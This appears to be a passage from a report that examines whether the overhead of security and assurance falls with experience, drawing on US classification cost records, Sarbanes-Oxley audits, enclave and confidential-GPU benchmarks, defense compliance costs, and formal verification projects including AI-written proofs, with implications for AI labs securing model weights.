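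Full collection stopped soon afterward. Bradley (2018), in *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*, suspended the form agencies used to report their costs, as the first step in a multiyear reform. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Policy Documents* page lists another waiver for fiscal 2020. The office later asked agencies a few narrower questions. A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw still provides for annual cost estimates to the president.

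Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, $714 million in 2022 and about $300 million in 2023. The Information Security Oversight Office (2024) thought this 80 percent drop was more likely due to agencies counting differently each year than to a real fall of that size, and called the estimating process "useless". Agencies reported $983 million for 2024, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

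Even perfect accounts of this kind would omit delay. Government spending on personnel security fell by 10 percent in fiscal 2017, which could look like greater efficiency. But contractors complained that year that the backlog of clearance investigations was stopping work on contracts and leaving them short of cleared staff. The estimates didn't include their lost time. They also left out the staff time spent on a new government-wide program for sensitive but unclassified information. Agencies had to start the program that year without extra money, so they assigned existing employees to it, and other work was left undone.

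The accounts don't give a reliable figure for security's share of agencies' budgets either, because classified security had no line of its own in their budget requests. The office asked for one in 2018. Without a separate line, these records can't show whether security took a growing share of what agencies spent on computing.

The series does show that long experience doesn't automatically make a security system efficient. In 2018 the office described the classification system as expanding but "hamstrung by old practices and outdated technology", with much of the review work still on paper. In 2025 it wrote that the system had operated largely unchanged for over seventy years. People can repeat a procedure for decades without improving it, particularly when no budget records what it costs.

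### Section 404: a control regime with a comparison group

Section 404, which covers internal controls over financial reporting, offers a cleaner test. One such control is a rule that the same employee can't both approve a payment and record it. Under part (a), managers assess these controls, and under part (b), an outside auditor tests them and reports on whether they work. In testimony to a congressional committee, Cunningham (2025) called the section's requirements by far the most consequential in the act.

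Supporters expected compliance to get cheaper quickly, once companies had documented their controls and auditors had learned what to test. One early forecast was that costs would fall about 42 percent in the second year. Surveyed companies reported that costs fell only 16 percent that year, although by the third year they were 35 percent below those of the first year.

If each annual audit counts as one unit of experience, the forecast implied a learning rate of 42 percent, just above the range of most measured rates. The actual second-year figure implies 16 percent. Under Wright's law, a 16 percent rate would have lowered costs by only about 24 percent by the third year. Costs actually fell further, which suggests that something besides practice contributed, probably the end of one-time expenses such as documenting unwritten procedures. A lab adopting a security standard could expect some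 early savings for the same reason, but it could infer little from them about its costs in the tenth year.

Companies also benefited from rule changes in 2007, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, issued new guidance for managers and approved a new standard for auditors. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed research on the act in *SOX After Ten Years* and concluded that costs had fallen over time and in response to changes in how regulators implemented it. Even this more optimistic reading of the record leaves open how much of the saving came from doing the same work better, since the new standard changed the work.

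Jenny McCallen and three other accounting researchers tried to isolate the cost of the outside audit and track it over the years, in a study they describe on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies generally had to comply with part (b) if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, was above $75 million. A company at $80 million probably resembles one at $70 million in most other respects, so the researchers can attribute a difference in their costs to the audit requirement. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and the researchers used a "fuzzy" version, which allows for some companies whose status doesn't match their side of the threshold.

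The study covered companies with a public float between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. It measured external costs by audit fees and internal costs by selling, general and administrative expenses, an accounting category that includes most office overhead. Over the whole period, companies subject to the audit paid 50 percent more in audit fees than exempt companies and had 25 percent higher administrative expenses.

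The premiums didn't fall in the second year or soon after. They also didn't fall immediately in 2007, when part (a) was extended to the smaller companies, though this might have been expected to narrow the gap. In 2009 and 2010 the audit fee premium shrank, and the administrative expense premium became statistically indistinguishable from zero. From 2011 both were back near their early levels.

McCallen and her coauthors connect the dip to regulators' concern that companies had become less attentive to their controls between 2005 and 2009. In 2010 regulators began scrutinizing auditors' testing more closely, and companies and auditors put more resources into testing in response. If that explanation is right, much of the apparent saving came from less checking. Gains in skill would probably not have vanished within a year or two.

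The study can't completely rule out learning. Auditors may have become faster at each test while regulators demanded more tests, in which case the cost per test fell but the total didn't. For a company just above the threshold, the bill stayed high either way. Administrative expenses are also a crude measure of the cost of controls, because they include sales staff and executives' pay. Finally, the result applies to small companies near the threshold. Large companies could have had savings that these didn't, which may be one reason the study and the earlier surveys disagree.

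### Savings from checking less

Regulators can also reduce compliance costs by exempting companies. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that exempting small companies from the outside audit saved them $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014. They weighed this saving against $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that failed to fix weak controls. They also found that companies' failure to disclose such weaknesses delayed a $935 million fall in market value, so investors overpaid for the shares in the meantime.

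*Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019) is less favorable to the audits. It found no evidence that they made financial statements more reliable or companies' disclosures of weak controls more informative. The two studies ask somewhat different questions, and together they leave the value of the audit unsettled for small companies. A later revision of the McCallen paper notes that in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with annual revenue below $100 million from the audits. The exemption lowered the total cost of Section 404 but did not make the remaining audits cheaper.

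The same confusion could arise with AI labs. If a government exempted labs from outside security testing, or let them test a smaller sample of controls, their overhead would fall immediately. An analyst who looked only at spending might then attribute the drop to experience.

### How far the comparison with security holds

Coates (2025), in testimony to the same congressional committee, describes responding to weak financial controls through policies, procedures, testing, internal auditing and dealings with external auditors and regulators. Nearly all of this work would be familiar to a security team preparing for an assessment. In both systems, skilled staff must gather evidence every year that controls work, so the record of Section 404 is most relevant to the assurance part of overhead. It suggests that labs should plan for outside assessment as a lasting expense, with early savings but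 no guarantee of further ones.

The evidence from financial controls is much less relevant to technology. Financial controls consist largely of people following procedures, whereas a lab's security would also rely on encryption, specialized chips and automated monitoring, which can improve without anyone at the lab becoming more experienced.

Coates and Srinivasan found that the direct costs of the act fell disproportionately on smaller companies. A documented procedure costs roughly the same to write whether a company has $100 million or $100 billion in revenue, so a wealthy frontier lab could easily pay for paperwork that would strain the companies in McCallen's sample. Its wealth would ease only the financial burden, however, and Section 404 has no equivalent to the delays of working in an isolated building.

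Accountants also face weaker opponents than a level 5 lab would. They guard against mistakes and dishonest employees, and some fraudsters adapt to new controls, but no foreign intelligence service spends $1 billion trying to falsify a company's accounts. In this respect, costs should have fallen more easily under Section 404, because the need for control grew mainly when regulators asked for more. A level 5 lab would have to satisfy demanding inspectors while also defending against attackers who keep improving.

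Failures are also easier to see in accounting. A company that misstates its profits may have to publish a correction, and researchers can use these corrections to test whether cheaper audits were worse. A spy who copies a model's weights has strong reason to hide the theft. If security assessments became cheaper because assessors had grown careless, a response like the 2010 crackdown might not come until long after the weights were stolen.

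## Benchmarks: secure enclaves and encryption from one generation to the next

Accounting records rarely separate the price of security from the amount bought. Benchmarks avoid this problem because engineers run the same program on the same machine with a protection switched on and then off, and the difference in speed is that protection's overhead. Manufacturers have released several generations of hardware enclaves since 2015, so enclaves are a good place to look for overhead that falls over time.

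Comparing overhead between generations is complicated because the protection also changes. The first version of AMD's enclave technology, SEV, only kept memory contents confidential. The second also protected the processor's registers, and the third, SEV-SNP, added defenses against tampering with memory, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023). If the third version slows a program as much as the first did, the customer gets more protection for the same overhead.

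### How an enclave works and where it loses time

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, under a control program called a hypervisor. The hypervisor, and anyone who takes it over, can normally read and change everything in a virtual machine's memory. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits, but *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, points out that these measures do not reduce what the hypervisor can do.

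An enclave removes those powers by isolating a region of memory even from the hypervisor. The processor also encrypts whatever the enclave writes to the memory chips, so anyone who reads them directly gets scrambled data. Remote attestation lets the owner check the enclave from a distance. The hardware measures the software loaded at startup and signs the result with a key that the owner can trace to the manufacturer. The owner checks this signature before sending any secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. Attestation is typically a one-time step that doesn't delay later requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

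Calculations inside the processor run at nearly full speed because the data there are already decrypted. Most of the lost time comes from moving data in and out. The processor has to encrypt and decrypt memory traffic, and a program has to leave the enclave and come back whenever it needs the operating system, for example to read a file. Network cards and graphics processors (GPUs) generally can't read the enclave's memory, so software copies the data into a shared area called a bounce buffer. A program that calculates for a long time on a little data therefore loses much less speed than one that constantly sends and receives data.

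### From SGX to whole virtual machines

Intel's SGX, which arrived in 2015, protects a single program or part of one. Early processors reserved only 128 MB of memory for it. Programs that needed more slowed down as the hardware moved data in and out of the reserved area, according to *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019). In *SCONE* (2016), Arnautov, Trach and colleagues built a tool for running ordinary applications in SGX and measured between 60 and 120 percent of their normal throughput.

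SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX instead protect a whole virtual machine. The fairest comparison of the two approaches uses a server that supports both. Coppolino, D'Antonio and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Evaluation of TEE technology Evolution*, ran NGINX, a popular web server program, on such a machine. The overhead was 67.6 percent with SGX and 28.6 percent with TDX. They also tested SEV, but that result is less reliable because they had to correct for a processor that was about 41 percent slower.

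The ranking reverses for some programs that mostly calculate. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, generated text with Meta's Llama 2 language model on one Intel server. SGX reduced throughput by 5 to 6 percent and TDX by 6 to 11 percent. Part of TDX's overhead came from running in a virtual machine, which reduced throughput by 2 to 5 percent even without security features. When the work was spread over two processor chips, TDX's overhead rose to 12 to 24 percent and SGX's to as much as 230 percent, largely because the software kept placing data in memory attached to the wrong chip.

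Poor settings can also make a new design look worse than it is. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) reports overheads of 16 percent for SEV-SNP and 18 percent for TDX when running BERT, an older language model, in very large virtual machines. The program's threads kept going to sleep and waking up, and each time the protected machine had to hand control to the hypervisor. Keeping the processors awake reduced the overheads to about 2 and 4 percent. But this moved some of the overhead from the program to the server, because idle processors then ran at full use and a cloud company couldn't lend their capacity to other customers.

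Overhead can be close to zero when a program communicates little. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) measured 0.8 percent for SEV-SNP on a program that only did calculations. Misono and colleagues recorded a 60 percent drop in throughput with TDX under heavy network traffic.

Each study used different programs, so these results don't form a trend from 2016 to 2026. They do show that protecting whole virtual machines greatly reduced the overhead for communication-heavy work but barely reduced it for calculation, where it was already low.

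It is easy to mistake faster hardware for lower overhead. *Generational Performance Leap for Azure Confidential Computing* (Rakeshginjupalli, 2025) describes a study commissioned by Microsoft and AMD, in which confidential virtual machines on newer AMD processors had 30 percent higher processor throughput than the previous generation. The security overhead on processor-heavy work was still 8 percent, compared with ordinary virtual machines on the same new chips. A lab that upgrades will finish its work sooner, but if the overhead stays at 8 percent, it will remain just as far behind a competitor that uses the same chips without the protection.

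### Confidential GPUs

AI labs do most of their computing on GPUs. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper generation (including the H100) and extended it in Blackwell (including the B200 and B300). The figures below come from tests that ran language models with confidential computing on and off.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues tested typical queries on several models (*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, 2024). Chrapek and colleagues repeated their Llama 2 test on a rented H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith, a team at Mozilla, sent requests to two models at a fixed rate (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues repeatedly switched one GPU between models (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). For Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid tested B200s on a single server (*Benchmarking Confidential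 Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), and NVIDIA tested its own B300.

| GPU | Source | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Zhu and colleagues | Most typical queries | Under 7% |
| H100 | Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2, various request sizes | 4–8% |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | Two models, fixed request rates | 15% and 17% |
| H100 | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Switching between models | 31–41% |
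| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | Large model on four or eight GPUs, tuned software | 1.5–3% |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | Small model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| B300 | NVIDIA | Large model, 4 to 256 simultaneous requests | 1–7.5% |

The table shows each loss as a share of unprotected speed. Wang and colleagues give higher figures, 17.7 and 21.1 percent, because they divide by the slower, protected speed. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues also compare against protected speed, reporting that throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without protection, which is a loss of 31 to 41 percent by the table's measure.

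The ranges for the two generations overlap, and the tests differ in models, software and number of GPUs, so they can't establish how much the overhead fell from Hopper to Blackwell. The lowest Blackwell figures also come from NVIDIA and from Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company where Asad and Grunseid work. However, Chrapek and colleagues note that Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory and its direct links to other GPUs, which the H100 leaves unencrypted. They expected the extra encryption to add noticeable overhead, but it apparently hasn't done so for answering queries with well-tuned software.

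The clearest improvement happened within one generation. Asad and Grunseid found that each task the main processor sends to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a synthetic test that sent 181 small tasks for every step of text generation, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the tasks into one cut the slowdown to 4 percent.

Protection also made the GPU wait while software copied each finished piece of text back to the main processor. Moving that copying to a separate worker cut the time per piece from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. The chip did not change, so the whole saving came from engineers learning how to use it. NVIDIA is helping to add such changes to widely used software.

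Training overhead has been harder to reduce. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight B200s took 11 to 13 percent longer in the standard number format and 24 percent longer in a more compact one. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange results, and the hardware has to encrypt all of that traffic. At 11 to 13 percent overhead, a lab with 100,000 GPUs would need 11,000 to 13,000 more to train at its old speed.

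That estimate may be too low, because frontier training uses many servers and the test used one. Under protection, data can't go straight from a GPU to the network and must pass through the main processor. Chrapek and colleagues cite a maximum of 3 gigabytes per second between protected servers, compared with 40 between unprotected ones. A new standard for connecting devices directly to enclaves could remove this extra step, but Asad and Grunseid's system didn't yet support it. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises "performance comparable to unencrypted models" from its third generation, Rubin, but gives no measurements.

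### Adapting programs to enclaves

The work of getting a program into an enclave has fallen more clearly than the slowdown from running it there. With the original SGX tools, programmers had to split an application into a trusted part that ran inside the enclave and an untrusted part that ran outside. Code inside an SGX enclave can't call the operating system directly, so they also had to design a safe way to pass each call out of the enclave.

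Tools such as SCONE, Gramine and Occlum soon took over much of this work. They add a layer that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system, so the program can run largely unchanged. With Gramine, a developer instead lists the files and libraries that the enclave may trust. Coppolino and colleagues found, however, that Node.js, a common system for running web applications, stalled under both Gramine and Occlum with more than 500 simultaneous clients. Chrapek and colleagues had trouble with requests that Gramine only partly supported, and found TDX considerably easier to use.

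Existing applications can run unmodified under TDX and SEV-SNP, and programs written for ordinary NVIDIA GPUs also run on confidential ones. A company that would once have redesigned its software can now move it in a standard virtual machine. The company still has to set up some protections itself, such as disk encryption, and may have to tune the software to avoid the large slowdowns described above.

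This convenience sacrifices some security. An SGX enclave can contain little more than the sensitive program, but a confidential virtual machine includes a complete operating system, typically millions of lines of code. A flaw anywhere in that code may expose the secrets inside. The newer approach therefore saves labor but doesn't meet the same security requirement. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the lost protection by running small enclaves inside a protected virtual machine. On calculation-heavy tests, these took an average of 4.8 percent longer than simulated enclaves.

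Enclaves also make some engineering work harder. On confidential GPUs, NVIDIA disables the tools that show programmers how long each operation takes, because the timings could leak secrets. Researchers trying to speed up a training run would have to work without these tools, and no benchmark measures the improvements they would miss.

### When someone breaks the protection

A benchmark measures the overhead of a protection as it was when tested. If researchers later find a flaw, fixing it may slow the machine again.

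The best-documented case began in 2018, when researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in how processors save time by guessing which instructions come next. The flaws let one program read another's secret data. Software makers issued fixes, many of which slowed computers. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) measured how much the fixes slowed eight processor designs released between 2014 and 2021.

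On tests that made heavy use of the operating system, the slowdown from software fixes for processor flaws fell from over 30 percent on the oldest Intel processors to under 3 percent on the newest. On a web browser test it stayed between 15 and 25 percent, and programs that mostly calculated lost almost no speed on any of the processors. The slowdown on the operating system tests fell mainly because newer processors made software fixes unnecessary. A 2014 Intel chip, for example, took about 610 cycles to clear its internal buffers each time it returned from the operating system to a program, and Intel's newest designs could skip the step. But none of the new chips had removed the flaws that required the browser fixes.

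The operating system result is strong evidence that the overhead of stopping a known attack can fall by a factor of ten in a few years. Fixes for new attacks then added back some of that overhead. Many systems had adopted retpoline, a software fix for Spectre, in place of a slower one. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that retpoline wasn't completely secure, and they put the overhead of closing the gap at 14 percent on affected AMD processors and 39 percent on affected Intel ones. In 2025, ETH Zurich researchers found another flaw in Intel processors, and Intel's patch for it added up to 2.7 percent overhead on a 2021 design.

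In October 2025, a team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium defeated the memory protection of two kinds of enclave, SGX and SEV-SNP, with a device that cost about $50. The same month, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secrets from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with newer memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The secrets included attestation keys, which let them pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. They showed that this also undermined the checks on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

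Both attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD responded that their enclaves are not meant to stop such attacks, so there was no patch and no new slowdown. Customers who need protection from physical attacks have to pay for measures such as guards, locked racks and equipment inspections, and enclave benchmarks do not include these costs. A lab with its own building can buy these measures itself, but a lab that rents servers has to rely on the cloud company's staff, even though it used an enclave mainly to avoid trusting them.

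### Encrypted web traffic

The overhead of encrypting web traffic has fallen much further. In the 2000s, many websites encrypted only their login and payment pages, partly because their owners believed that encrypting everything would require extra servers. When Google made encryption the default for Gmail in 2010, its engineers reported that it used less than 1 percent of the servers' processing power and required no additional machines. The same year, Intel began adding special instructions for encryption to its processors, which further reduced the processing required.

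The remaining obstacle was getting and maintaining the certificate that a website needs to offer encrypted pages, which proves that the site controls its address. Owners usually had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that opened to the public in late 2015, issues certificates for free and automates the whole process. It reported that the share of web pages loaded over encrypted connections rose from 58 percent in mid-2017 to 81 percent in early 2020. Over the same period, the number of websites it served grew from 46 million to 192 million, while its annual budget grew from $2.61 million to $3.35 million. Its cost per website therefore fell from about 5.7 cents to 1.7 cents.

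Automation has also made it practical to require more frequent certificate renewal. Browser makers and certificate issuers agreed in 2025 to reduce the maximum life of a certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 days by 2029, which limits the damage from a stolen or wrongly issued certificate. Renewing by hand eight times a year would be a nuisance for a small website, but automatic renewal involves little extra work.

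High-assurance security has few of the advantages that made this possible. Millions of websites needed the same product, and software could automatically check whether an applicant controlled an address. A frontier lab could expect similar savings on standard components such as encrypted connections between its servers, but not on shielded buildings or background checks.

### Compliance enclaves for defense contractors

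Small defense contractors have tried to share security costs more directly. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon began writing into new contracts in November 2025, companies that handle sensitive but unclassified military information must show that they protect it. Level 2 covers 110 requirements from a NIST standard. Some companies may assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at more capable attackers, and government staff assess the companies.

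The Pentagon published cost estimates with its 2024 rule. The Level 2 figures cover a three-year cycle, including yearly confirmations that the company still complies.

| Requirement | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, self-assessment | $37,000 | $49,000 |
| Level 2, outside assessment | $105,000 | $118,000 |
| Level 3, initial engineering | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3, yearly engineering | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

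The Level 2 estimates cover only the cost of assurance. They exclude the security measures themselves because earlier contracts already required them. Using an outside assessor adds almost $70,000 for a company of either size. A contractor with 20 employees would pay about $5,200 per employee for an outside assessment, and one with 2,000 would pay about $59. These figures are all forecasts made before the program started, so they can't show whether costs are falling.

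A cost that barely depends on a company's size is a good candidate for sharing. A compliance enclave provider usually builds the enclave on an accredited cloud service and rents it to many contractors. Providers commonly charge per user, so each contractor's bill depends on how many of its employees handle the sensitive information.

A hypothetical company has 200 employees, 20 of whom do defense work. At illustrative annual prices, bringing its whole network up to the standard costs $3,000 per employee, or $600,000, while an enclave costs $5,000 per user, or $100,000 for the 20 defense workers. The enclave saves the company $500,000 despite the higher price per person because it covers far fewer people. This reduction in scope would save money even if the company built the enclave itself.

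Sharing an environment also saves money. A provider that spends $2 million designing and documenting one can recover the money by charging 100 customers $20,000 each, and no small contractor could build its own for that price. But each customer still has to train its staff, control who gets an account, secure its offices and obtain its own certification, although the provider's documents can shorten the assessment.

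Frontier labs could use compliance enclaves for government paperwork or a small classified project. Enclaves would save them much less on protecting model weights. A large share of a lab's researchers and most of its computers work with the weights every day, so the enclave would have to include almost the whole lab.

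## Project records: the price of mathematically proved software

Formal verification is one of the most demanding forms of assurance. Engineers write a specification, an exact mathematical description of what a program must do, and then prove that the program meets it. A program called a proof assistant checks every step. The proof covers every case, whereas tests cover only the cases that someone tries. The work is almost entirely skilled labor, and several projects recorded how much they used, so their records are a fairly direct test of whether practice makes high assurance cheaper.

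### The Standard Mail Guard

The Standard Mail Guard passes email between secret and unclassified US government networks. It began as LOCK, a secure operating system that Honeywell and its spin-off Secure Computing built for the government between 1987 and 1992 for about $23 million. The designers aimed for A1, then the highest grade in the government's criteria for secure computers. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) separates the cost of assurance from the cost of the software, using the hours that the contract required staff to log by task.

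| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Designing, writing and testing the security-critical software | 64,448 |
| Writing formal specifications and supporting lemmas (intermediate results) | 21,635 |
| Matching the specifications to the code | 9,217 |
| Proving that the design obeyed the security policy | 6,729 |

The last three rows total 37,581 hours, or 58 percent of the first row. Across the whole software effort, assurance added only 26 percent, because much of the system needed no special checking.

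Smith thinks 58 percent may be somewhat too high, since the security-critical software also needed a share of the system-wide planning and testing, which the first row omits. But LOCK never completed its A1 evaluation, so the figure leaves out part of the cost of reaching that grade. Secure Computing couldn't afford the expensive revisions that evaluators might demand, so it gave its assurance documents directly to customers instead. The proofs covered only LOCK's design, and the team matched only part of the code to that design.

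The formal work found 68 percent of the known flaws in the mechanism that kept classification levels apart, but in a 90-day study of the Mail Guard, only 12 percent of all flaws were in that mechanism. Even with its proofs, LOCK was too unreliable for serious use, and its developers needed extensive testing to turn it into a product.

### What seL4 cost

The next landmark project, seL4, extended proof from the design to the code. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its first complete proof, from 2009, covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and was itself 200,000 lines long, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4. The group puts the total work at about 25 person-years and thinks it could do the job again in fewer than 10.

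Klein expected the same team to need 8 to 10 person-years for a similar kernel, at least 60 percent less than the 25 spent on the first. Most of that saving would come from not having to build the tools again, since Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* attributes only about 12 of the 25 person-years to the kernel proof itself. Compared with those 12, the estimate is 17 to 33 percent lower, which is an ordinary learning rate if the second kernel counts as one doubling of experience under Wright's law. The team never redid the kernel, so the forecast is untested.

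Published costs per line differ mainly because only some include the tools. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a paper by the seL4 researchers and the defense contractor General Dynamics, gives $362 per line for the proof that the kernel works correctly and another $78 for later proofs of security properties such as confidentiality.

| Cost per line | What it covers | Source |
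|---|---|---|
| About $700 | All 25 person-years, including tools and discarded work | Klein |
| Under $350 | The 12 person-years spent on the kernel proof | Klein |
| $362 | The correctness proof | Potts and colleagues |
| $440 | The correctness and security proofs | Potts and colleagues |
| About $230 | Forecast for a similar kernel by the same team | Klein |
| About $200 | Forecast for a similar effort in 2014 | Potts and colleagues |

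The researchers aren't consistent about whether the lower totals include the cost of creating the kernel. Potts and colleagues describe $362 as the cost of the correctness proof. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the microkerneldude blog by Gernot Heiser, who led the seL4 research group, puts the cost of design, implementation and proof together at under $400.

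The seL4 researchers often compare these costs with $1,000 a line, which they call an industry rule of thumb for conventional certification at EAL6, the second-highest of seven levels in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. At this price, a kernel of seL4's size would cost $8.7 million. But Heiser traces the number to a single company, Green Hills Software, which estimated the full cost of its own high-assurance microkernel in about 2006. Green Hills had relevant experience. Dark Reading's *Commercial availability of NSA-certified OS casts spotlight on best practices* (2008) reported that the company's Integrity-178B operating system had received an EAL6+ certificate.

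The $1,000 also pays for more kinds of work, including testing, evaluation and certification. Klein concedes that the comparison is "not entirely fair". According to *seL4 Proofs & Certification*, a page by the seL4 project, the kernel's proofs go beyond what even EAL7 demands. But the Common Criteria also require evidence about things like testing and the product's life cycle, so a customer who needs the certificate still has to pay for that work.

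Heiser estimates that seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio, a well-engineered but unproved microkernel from a similar university setting. That is an overhead of 100 to 200 percent, compared with LOCK's 58 percent, but the seL4 team also proved much more. Assuming 1,800 hours per person-year, seL4's kernel proof took about 2.5 hours per line of C, while LOCK's formal work took about a third of an hour. Verification tools had improved greatly between the two projects, and researchers apparently used the improvement to attempt harder proofs. Neither project shows what it would have cost to meet LOCK's easier requirement with seL4's tools.

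Proofs also need upkeep. Potts and colleagues note that engineers can rerun a proof after changing the code and see immediately what no longer holds, whereas conventional assurance requires an expensive new review. Extending the proofs to a new type of processor takes much more work. Proofcraft, a company that extends the seL4 proofs, completed the correctness proof for 64-bit Arm processors in 2024, the integrity proof in 2025 and the confidentiality proof in August 2026, 17 years after the original proof (Proofcraft, 2026).

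### Is the price per line falling?

*Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security* (Gligor, Perrig and Basin, 2023) argues that the cost of formal verification has fallen dramatically. Slides from a talk by Gligor and colleagues give the dates.

| Year | System | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | seL4 | $362 |
| 2014 | Ironclad, a set of secure applications | $128 |
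| 2020 | A small kernel that isolates input and output devices | $225 |
| 2020 | EverCrypt, a cryptographic library | $40 |

The first three figures fall and then rise, and they describe different kinds of software, so they don't establish a trend or show whether anyone got better at the same task. Size could explain much of the difference between the two kernels. In Heiser's experience, proof effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size, so the cost per line is proportional to size. The 2020 kernel was about half as large as seL4, so by this rule it would have cost about $181 a line without any learning. The actual figure of $225 assumes that a person-year costs $300,000. At the roughly $250,000 implied by Klein's figures, it would be about $188.

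EverCrypt is much cheaper, but cryptographic functions already have exact mathematical definitions, which most software lacks. Gligor and colleagues acknowledge that readers could question whether the projects are comparable, but call the trend "unmistakable". They use the figure of $40 a line to estimate that verifying three components of up to 72,500 lines each would cost at most $8.7 million. At $225 a line, the same work could cost $49 million.

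A closer comparison comes from Heiser's group, which verified parts of a file system written in Cogent, a programming language designed to make proofs easier. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. But those parts totaled only 500 lines, so size could again account for the whole difference. File systems written in Cogent also used about twice as much processor time as versions written in C.

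### When AI writes the proofs

AI has reduced the labor of writing proofs far more than practice appears to have done in these earlier records. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, list AI provers from 2019 to 2026 that proved only about 12 to 48 percent of the theorems they attempted. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* still used a theorem from seL4 to illustrate why existing language models struggled with real systems software. By July, Kan and colleagues had reached 100 percent on some of the hardest proofs in the field.

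Researchers tested Claude Opus 4.7 on Iris, a framework for proving facts about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They removed the human-written proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in its core and had the model write new ones without internet access. A proof assistant checked each attempt and returned any error, and the model could retry up to 30 times. The model proved every lemma, 79 percent of them on the first attempt. This took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma on average, while an expert can spend hours or days on a hard one. The model also proved all 217 lemmas in an existing verification of standard libraries for the programming language Rust.

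The original proofs are public, so the model might have memorized some. Kan and colleagues found that the model's proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. The model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, another proof assistant. But the experiment kept the human experts' definitions and their division of the work into lemmas, which is a bigger limitation for estimating cost.

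*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports human effort in more detail. Two researchers directed Claude to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, over 102 days. The AI agents ran for 2,153 hours, and the researchers wrote 6,058 prompts, or about 59 a day. Most were brief instructions to finish a particular proof. In the longer ones, the researchers decided how to represent part of the system. Even if both worked full time, they spent less than seven person-months, compared with 12 person-years on seL4's kernel proof. The systems are too different for an exact comparison, but a twentyfold difference is much larger than the 17 to 33 percent that Klein expected from repetition.

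*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey directed AI agents to produce a chain of proofs from application code to a processor design in only five weeks, using consumer AI subscriptions. No human reviewed the proofs. Hickey focused on design decisions and on what the agents should prove.

AI companies have applied the method to widely used software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with Theorem, a verification company. According to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, the project converted existing tests into specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the programs fail. The work exposed hundreds of flaws that testing had missed. The proofs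 total about 180 million lines but mainly rule out memory errors, which is a much narrower requirement than seL4's full correctness. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

The dollar cost is less clear, partly because Hickey and Kan and colleagues paid for subscriptions rather than for each request. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in model fees, based on an earlier prover's average of $12.60 per problem. By Klein's figures, the human work on the kernel proof cost about $3 million. The estimate leaves out the cost of people to write the specification, but better provers could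 lower the fees. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), for example, describes one that adjusts how much reasoning it does at each step.

Cheaper proofs may not reduce a lab's total overhead. Anthropic argues that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so easily that standard defenses are no longer enough. If so, labs will have to prove software that they would once have only tested.

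### What a proof leaves uncovered

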